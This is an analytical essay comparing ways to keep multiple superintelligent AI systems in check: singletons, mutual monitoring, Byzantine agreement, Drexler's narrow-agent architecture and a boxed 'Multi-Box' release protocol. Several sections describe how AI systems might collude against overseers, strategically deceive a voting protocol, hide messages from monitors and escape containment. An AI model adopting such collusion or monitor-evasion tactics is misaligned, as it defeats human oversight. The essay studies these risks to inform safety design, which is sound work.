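In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that a singleton would be able to prevent any threat to its own rule, from inside or outside, and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth wouldn't qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. A singleton could be a democracy, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. The machine might do so little beyond keeping the peace that people would hardly notice it.

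Bostrom mainly argues that a singleton could solve problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. Two powers in an arms race might both prefer to stop, but neither can safely stop unless it knows that the other has. Powers racing to settle space face the same problem if the race burns up the resources both sides wanted.

A ruler can enforce an agreement without knowing much about the parties' goals. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a water program gains one point by pumping extra, whatever its neighbour does. Suppose a ruler catches a cheat with probability d and takes F points from it. Cheating then pays only if

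1 > dF.

If the ruler catches one cheat in four, a program does better by keeping the agreement whenever the penalty is above four points. The ruler has to watch the pumps and know what each program strongly prefers not to lose, which is much easier than verifying its values.

The monitor also has to remain strong enough to penalize the programs it governs. If those programs keep improving themselves, the monitor must improve too, and it then has to verify its own successors. A second monitor could watch the first, but someone would have to verify the second. The first monitor could avoid this regress by forbidding everyone, including itself, to become more capable, but those it governs would lose whatever benefits better minds could have brought them. Its makers could also keep it simple enough to prove things about, but cleverer programs might then find ways around it.

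A central monitor therefore reduces the number of minds to verify, but a mistake about the one that remains would do far more harm. Bostrom accepts this. When a country adopts a ruinous economic system today, other countries can overtake it, its people can leave, and reformers can point to better-run neighbours. None of this would happen under a bad singleton, which might use surveillance and mind control to last forever. He suggests that a good singleton could reduce the danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it.

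Bostrom nevertheless thinks life from Earth will more likely than not eventually form a singleton. He points to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nations, and to technologies such as reliable lie detection that would make central control easier. The trend is fairly weak evidence, since it hasn't yet produced a world government. Bostrom also acknowledges that cryptography could make central control harder.

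### Many systems that check each other

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann regard a single ruler as the greater danger, even if its designers intend it to be benevolent. They follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that political thought advanced when people stopped asking who should rule and asked whether there had to be a single ruler. In their view, civilisation is already a superintelligence made of people, companies and machines. They think its safety depends on having no utility function, because it works by negotiation among parties with different ends.

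They also argue that designers who could give a superintelligence the right top-level goal could use the same ability to set up many systems that hold each other in check. This doesn't quite follow, because a designer who can write one program's goal exactly may still be unable to stop a rival from deploying a stronger program. Their better argument is that checks and balances don't require anyone to settle what humanity values, which philosophers have failed to do for thousands of years.

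*Welcome New Players*, a book chapter from the Foresight Institute, a California organisation concerned with advanced technology, develops the idea using the United States Constitution as a model, which gives officials limited powers and sets institutions against each other. It argues that if AI systems can get what they want only through voluntary exchange, people need not worry about the systems' goals, because a system that wants more resources has to offer something for them. The chapter adds the condition that the rest of the world must remain much larger than any single system. A small system has good reason to support rules that let it trade with everyone else, but a system that could defeat everyone else doesn't need those rules.

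Somebody still has to watch for cheating, and Peterson and colleagues describe three options. A central authority can watch everyone, which tends to lead to abuse. Everyone can watch everyone else, including the authorities, which destroys privacy. The third option is a network of automatic monitors that keeps what it observes confidential unless it detects something all parties agreed in advance to treat as an alarm. Peterson and colleagues prefer this network but admit it would be hard to build. They cite an early experiment by the US National Security Agency, a surveillance program called ThinThread that encrypted data about individuals until a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

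For the most dangerous technologies, they propose a system of watchers that also watch each other and act immediately against any watcher that malfunctions. They say this system would hold "an effective monopoly of force". This makes it similar to Bostrom's singleton, which need not be a single mind. By his definition, a moral code could become a singleton if those who followed it favoured each other, giving everyone else a reason to adopt it. The two sides therefore agree more than their language suggests, since both want something that no individual system can defy. They disagree about whether one mind should control it.

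### Agreeing when some systems lie

Watchers must agree on what they have seen and what to do about it, even if some of them are lying. This is harder than it sounds, as Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). They imagine generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger, and some of whom are traitors. One general sends an order to the others, and a solution has to meet two requirements:

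- All the loyal generals who receive an order follow the same one.
- If the sender is loyal, they follow the order it sent.

Suppose three programs, A, B and C, control floodgates that must open or shut together, and C gives the order. One of the three may be faulty, and their messages are unsigned, so any program can misreport what another told it.

1. In one case, C is honest and tells both to open. B is faulty and tells A, "C told me to shut." A has to open, because C is honest.
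2. In another case, C is faulty. It tells A to open and B to shut. B is honest and tells A, "C told me to shut."
3. A has received exactly the same messages in both cases, so it has to do the same thing, which is to open.
4. By the same reasoning, B has to obey the order it received from C, which was to shut. Two honest programs have now done opposite things.

A fourth program, D, solves the problem. C sends its order to the other three, each tells the other two what it received, and each follows the majority. If C orders "open" and D is faulty, A still receives "open" from both C and B, so D can't outvote them. If C is faulty and sends "open" to two programs and "shut" to the third, those three accurately report to each other what they received, so they all end up with the same list and all open.

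In general, n systems can cope with m faulty ones only if

n ≥ 3m + 1,

so ten systems can tolerate three. Nine can't. If they could, three programs could each simulate three of the nine. One faulty program would then control only three of the simulated systems, and the method for nine would solve the case of three programs, which is impossible. Agreeing only approximately, for example to open the gates within ten minutes of each other, is just as hard. The method of Lamport and colleagues also requires many messages. With ten systems and up to three faulty, a single order takes

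9 + 9×8 + 9×8×7 + 9×8×7×6 = 3,609 messages.

Signatures that nobody can forge remove the limit, because a program can no longer misreport what another sent. The honest programs can then agree on an order no matter how many others are faulty. But a signature doesn't stop a program from voting dishonestly, so a majority vote still needs enough honest voters.

The theorem helps designers of reliable computers, but it doesn't show that superintelligences would be safe without a ruler. It guarantees agreement among ten systems if at most three are faulty, but it doesn't show that so few will be. If all ten learned the same bad goal from the same training data, the guarantee doesn't apply. The method also assumes that the receiver of an unsigned message knows who sent it. A program that could pose as a hundred others would outvote the rest, and the agents in the July 2026 attack had trouble with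 impersonation on a much smaller scale.

The theorem also doesn't account for power. Nine programs may agree that the tenth should shut down but be unable to force it to if it controls the largest dam. They may also agree on something harmful. Lamport and colleagues wanted to prevent a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they didn't try to define a bad plan. If the honest programs all rely on the same wrong flood forecast, they can follow the method exactly and still flood the town.

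### Narrow systems and the problem of collusion

All these proposals treat superintelligences as minds that pursue goals of their own. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argues that this picture comes from an idealised model of human decision-makers and that AI need not take this form. His 2025 essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes an alternative, the "agency architecture", which divides a large task among many systems, much as an organisation does. Some models compete to propose plans, and people choose among the plans with advice from rival systems that look for problems in them. Specialised agents carry out the steps within a budget and schedule, and other systems monitor the work and report to people.

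Drexler answers the usual objection, that the systems would collude against the people in charge, by arguing that collusion depends on conditions designers control. Collusion is harder when there are many different systems, when information passes only through a few narrow channels, when each decision stands alone instead of being part of repeated dealings, and when one informer can ruin the plot. He adds that engineers have ordinary reasons to prefer these conditions, since competing models give better answers, auditors catch mistakes, and a model that stays fixed from one problem to the next gives stable results.

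A calculation shows why numbers might matter. Suppose a system scores 10 if it does its job honestly, 50 if it joins a plot that succeeds, and 0 if the plot fails. The plot succeeds only if everyone joins, and each system thinks every other one has an independent 90 per cent chance of joining. With five systems, joining is worth

0.9⁴ × 50 ≈ 33,

so it beats honesty. With twenty, it is worth 0.9¹⁹ × 50 ≈ 7, and a selfish system does better by staying honest.

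The result depends heavily on whether the systems decide independently. If twenty systems reason so similarly that they will all make the same choice, the plot is worth 50 to each of them, and adding more systems makes no difference. Like the two FairBots, they may be able to cooperate without exchanging messages. They also don't need to share goals. Unless their goals are exact opposites, there will usually be some outcome they all prefer to continued supervision.

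Narrow channels can also carry more than their designers expect. The Foresight Institute chapter describes an experiment by Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues in which an AI had negative inside information about Microsoft. It was not supposed to disclose this information, but it could discuss the weather. When asked about the shares, it made a remark about clouds on the horizon. People found the remark cryptic, but a second AI worked out the hidden warning and changed its investment advice.

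Drexler has the stronger argument against the claim that superintelligent systems will always collude, because nobody has shown that every possible arrangement of them would lead to collusion. But an engineer needs to know that one particular arrangement will work, and cannot safely test it on superintelligences. Present systems offer limited reassurance, since none of the agents in the July 2026 attack is known to have reported the others to a person.

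Drexler's architecture also protects only the people who adopt it. Someone else might still build a dangerous system through incompetence or malice, so he concludes that "stable AI safety requires stable defense."

### The Multi-Box Protocol

Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, tries to use superintelligences to verify each other before any of them is free to act. The proposal assumes that people have already solved two problems: how to build superintelligences that differ significantly from each other, and how to confine each one in a "box" that it can't escape. It then works as follows:

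1. Each system stays in its own box. It can't contact people, and it can reach other systems only by posting to a shared record.
2. A system that wants to change its own software or hardware posts a request. The others vote on whether the change would make it more able or more willing to escape.
3. When a system has made itself aligned, it posts a proof of this in ordinary language. Monitors outside the boxes attach a description of its current hardware and software, which the system can't edit.
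4. The other systems accept the proof or point out a flaw. None of them can see how the others judged it.
5. The protocol finds the largest group of systems that usually agree with each other and treats the group's majority view as correct. Systems gain reputation when they match this view and lose it when they don't.
6. Any system can report a hidden message in another's posts. If the group confirms the report, the protocol destroys the sender and gives the informer a very large reward.
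7. The protocol releases a system if it has a high reputation and several other systems with high reputations have accepted its proof. After the first release, a system that is already free also audits the record before each new one.

To check the proofs, the protocol relies on agreement between systems that can't talk to each other. It doesn't use human checkers because Negozio thinks they would be too slow and too easily fooled. He compares the protocol to a professor whose students say they missed an exam because of a flat tyre. The professor separates them and asks each one which tyre it was. Their answers will match if the story is true, but probably won't if they made it up and didn't prepare an answer.

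Negozio supports the idea with a theorem. Suppose two honest systems make independent errors with probabilities ε₁ and ε₂. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) + ε₁ε₂.

If two honest systems each err 10 per cent of the time, they agree on 82 per cent of items. The theorem assumes that a dishonest system agrees with any other system only half the time, as if by chance. With enough items, the honest systems then stand out. For ten systems and a suitable threshold for agreement, Negozio's bound on the chance of picking out the wrong group is about 1 per cent after 200 items and falls exponentially after that.

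The main objection is that dishonest systems have no reason to vote at random. A single deceiver could judge every item honestly until its vote on one important proof mattered, and until then it would agree with the honest systems as often as they agree with each other. Several deceivers could do more damage. Suppose four of the ten systems are honest and six approve any proof that would help AI systems escape their boxes. If the six make errors at the same rate as the honest systems, they also agree with each other 82 per cent of the time. Because they are the majority, the protocol treats their view as the truth and lowers the reputation of the four honest systems.

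Negozio argues that liars couldn't settle on the same lie, because there are infinitely many false definitions of alignment and only one true one. But some choices stand out more than others. Two people who have to meet in a city without arranging a place, for example, go somewhere famous. The protocol assumes that every system wants to be released, and that shared wish could easily lead them to the same lie. Systems trained on the same human writing might also make the same honest mistake about what alignment means.

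One variation runs several separate groups and releases no candidate until every group has produced one. The candidates then audit each other's records, and one honest candidate is enough to block the rest. This is an improvement if at least one group produces an honest candidate. But it requires boxing more superintelligences, and Negozio acknowledges that each one adds to the risk of an escape. If every box had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one of twenty would fail would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent.

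### Minds that verify each other or merge

Some people expect superintelligences to manage without a central monitor because they could read each other's code, prove that they will keep their agreements, or build a joint successor. Earlier sections describe serious obstacles to each of these for two minds, and adding more minds creates others. If 100 minds all have to verify each other, there are 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs, and whenever one mind changes itself, the other 99 have to check it again. A central monitor would need to check only 100 minds, which may be a reason for the minds to create one.

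Minds that can verify each other would also have to deal with a mind that refused inspection. They could decline to trade with it, but that wouldn't stop it from attacking them, so they would still need a common defence. They could instead merge into a single mind, which would give them the advantages of Bostrom's singleton. But if they gave the merged mind the wrong goals, they would already have handed over the resources they needed to correct it.

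### Whether attack is easier than defence

The case for mutual checking depends on whether the law-abiding systems can defeat one that breaks the rules. Suppose a system controls a share s of the world's strength, and an attacker needs k units of strength to overcome each unit of defence. The system can defeat all the others together if

s > k(1 − s), which means s > k/(1 + k).

If attack and defence are equally easy (k = 1), a conqueror needs more than half of the world's strength. If defence is three times easier (k = 3), it needs more than three-quarters. If attack is ten times easier (k = 0.1), it needs only about 9 per cent, so any one of ten equally strong systems could conquer the other nine.

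When attack is much easier than defence, mutual checking fails and a ruler becomes much more attractive. A ruler is also more likely to arise, because whichever system strikes first may defeat all the others, and there is no reason to expect that system to have good goals. When defence is easier, a ruler is less necessary and no system can easily seize power.

Growth can upset the balance even if no system attacks another. Suppose k is 1 and one of ten equal systems improves faster, so that the ratio of its strength to that of all the others combined grows by 10 per cent a year. The ratio rises from 1:9 to 1:1 in about 23 years. To prevent this, the others would have to restrain a system that had done nothing but improve faster, which is hard to reconcile with the Foresight Institute's principle of voluntary exchange. The alternative is to let it grow and hope that it keeps following the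 rules after the others can no longer enforce them.

The value of k probably varies by type of attack. Defence looks most promising in software. Peterson and colleagues point to seL4, the small core of an operating system, which has a formal proof of security and survived a full-scale simulated attack. Even a superintelligence can't break a correct proof, although this one assumes that the hardware works as its designers describe. The obstacle is adoption, since the world has built trillions of dollars' worth of software on insecure foundations, even though engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s.

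Physical weapons are more worrying. Satellites can observe a nuclear programme, but a few people in a small laboratory could work unnoticed on a biological weapon, and later perhaps on weapons made by molecular machines. Peterson and colleagues note that present surveillance hasn't stopped even the enormous illegal drug trade. They would prefer to deploy a network of defensive machines everywhere at once, with a design anyone can inspect. But whoever was ready first might use its lead to attack, and fear of this gives everyone else a reason to attack sooner. Peterson and colleagues "see no simple answer" to this.

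Trying to create a singleton leads to the same trap. The Foresight Institute's chapter points out that a nuclear power that believes a rival's AI will soon take over the world has a reason to strike first, even if its belief is wrong. Bostrom also accepts that creating a singleton by force could be costly and dangerous. To reach either arrangement safely, rivals would therefore need some agreement before the technology is ready, when none of them can yet rely on superintelligences to verify the agreement.

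### How alike the minds are

Similarity among minds makes mutual checking less effective but makes verification and merger easier. Similar minds are more likely to share a fault or agree on the same plot. However, two programs with similar designs can more easily prove things about each other, and those with similar goals give up less when they merge.

If most superintelligences were copies of a few models, they might avoid conflict with each other quite easily, but they would be bad at monitoring each other. If the most common model had a fault, its copies could hold most of the world's power and share a reason to use it. Very different models would find it harder to collude but also harder to agree, so the case for an outside enforcer would be stronger.

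Designers can create some of this variety, as Drexler proposes, by giving systems different training, information and tasks. But they can't be sure it will last. Systems that improve themselves may discover the same best methods and come to reason alike, even if their goals remain different. Their decisions about whether to join a plot would then be less independent, just as the systems became more dangerous.

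### Whether the peace would include people

Superintelligences could live in peace with each other and still treat people badly. According to the Foresight Institute's chapter, there is some hope in comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. A superintelligence might leave some work to people because its time was worth more elsewhere.

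However, the principle doesn't guarantee that people could live on what they earned. Suppose a farmer can grow food worth 10 on a field each year, and a superintelligence could use the same field to produce something worth 1,000. If she owns the field, she can get rich by renting it out, but if she is a tenant, the superintelligence can outbid her and she loses her living, even though every exchange was voluntary. Peterson and colleagues would address this by gradually giving people tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space. These rights would help only if the superintelligences respected them and much cleverer negotiators didn't talk people into selling them too cheaply.

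Superintelligences might protect people's property out of caution, since a mind that expects stronger minds to appear later has some reason to support a rule against the strong robbing the weak. But such a mind could get much of the same protection from a narrower rule, such as respecting the property of any mind that can prove it will do the same. People couldn't offer that proof because they have no readable code. The chapter notes the danger that AI systems might "out-cooperate" humans in this way. Humans' treatment of animals shows how badly a species can fare when it has no part in making the rules. A central ruler wouldn't necessarily be kinder, since it would protect people only if its own goals included them.

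The chapter suggests that people could use AI agents with open code to negotiate and carry out agreements for them. Such an agent could give other minds the proofs that its owner can't. But to deal with superintelligences on equal terms, it would have to be far more capable than its owner, and she would have to decide whether it served her goals.
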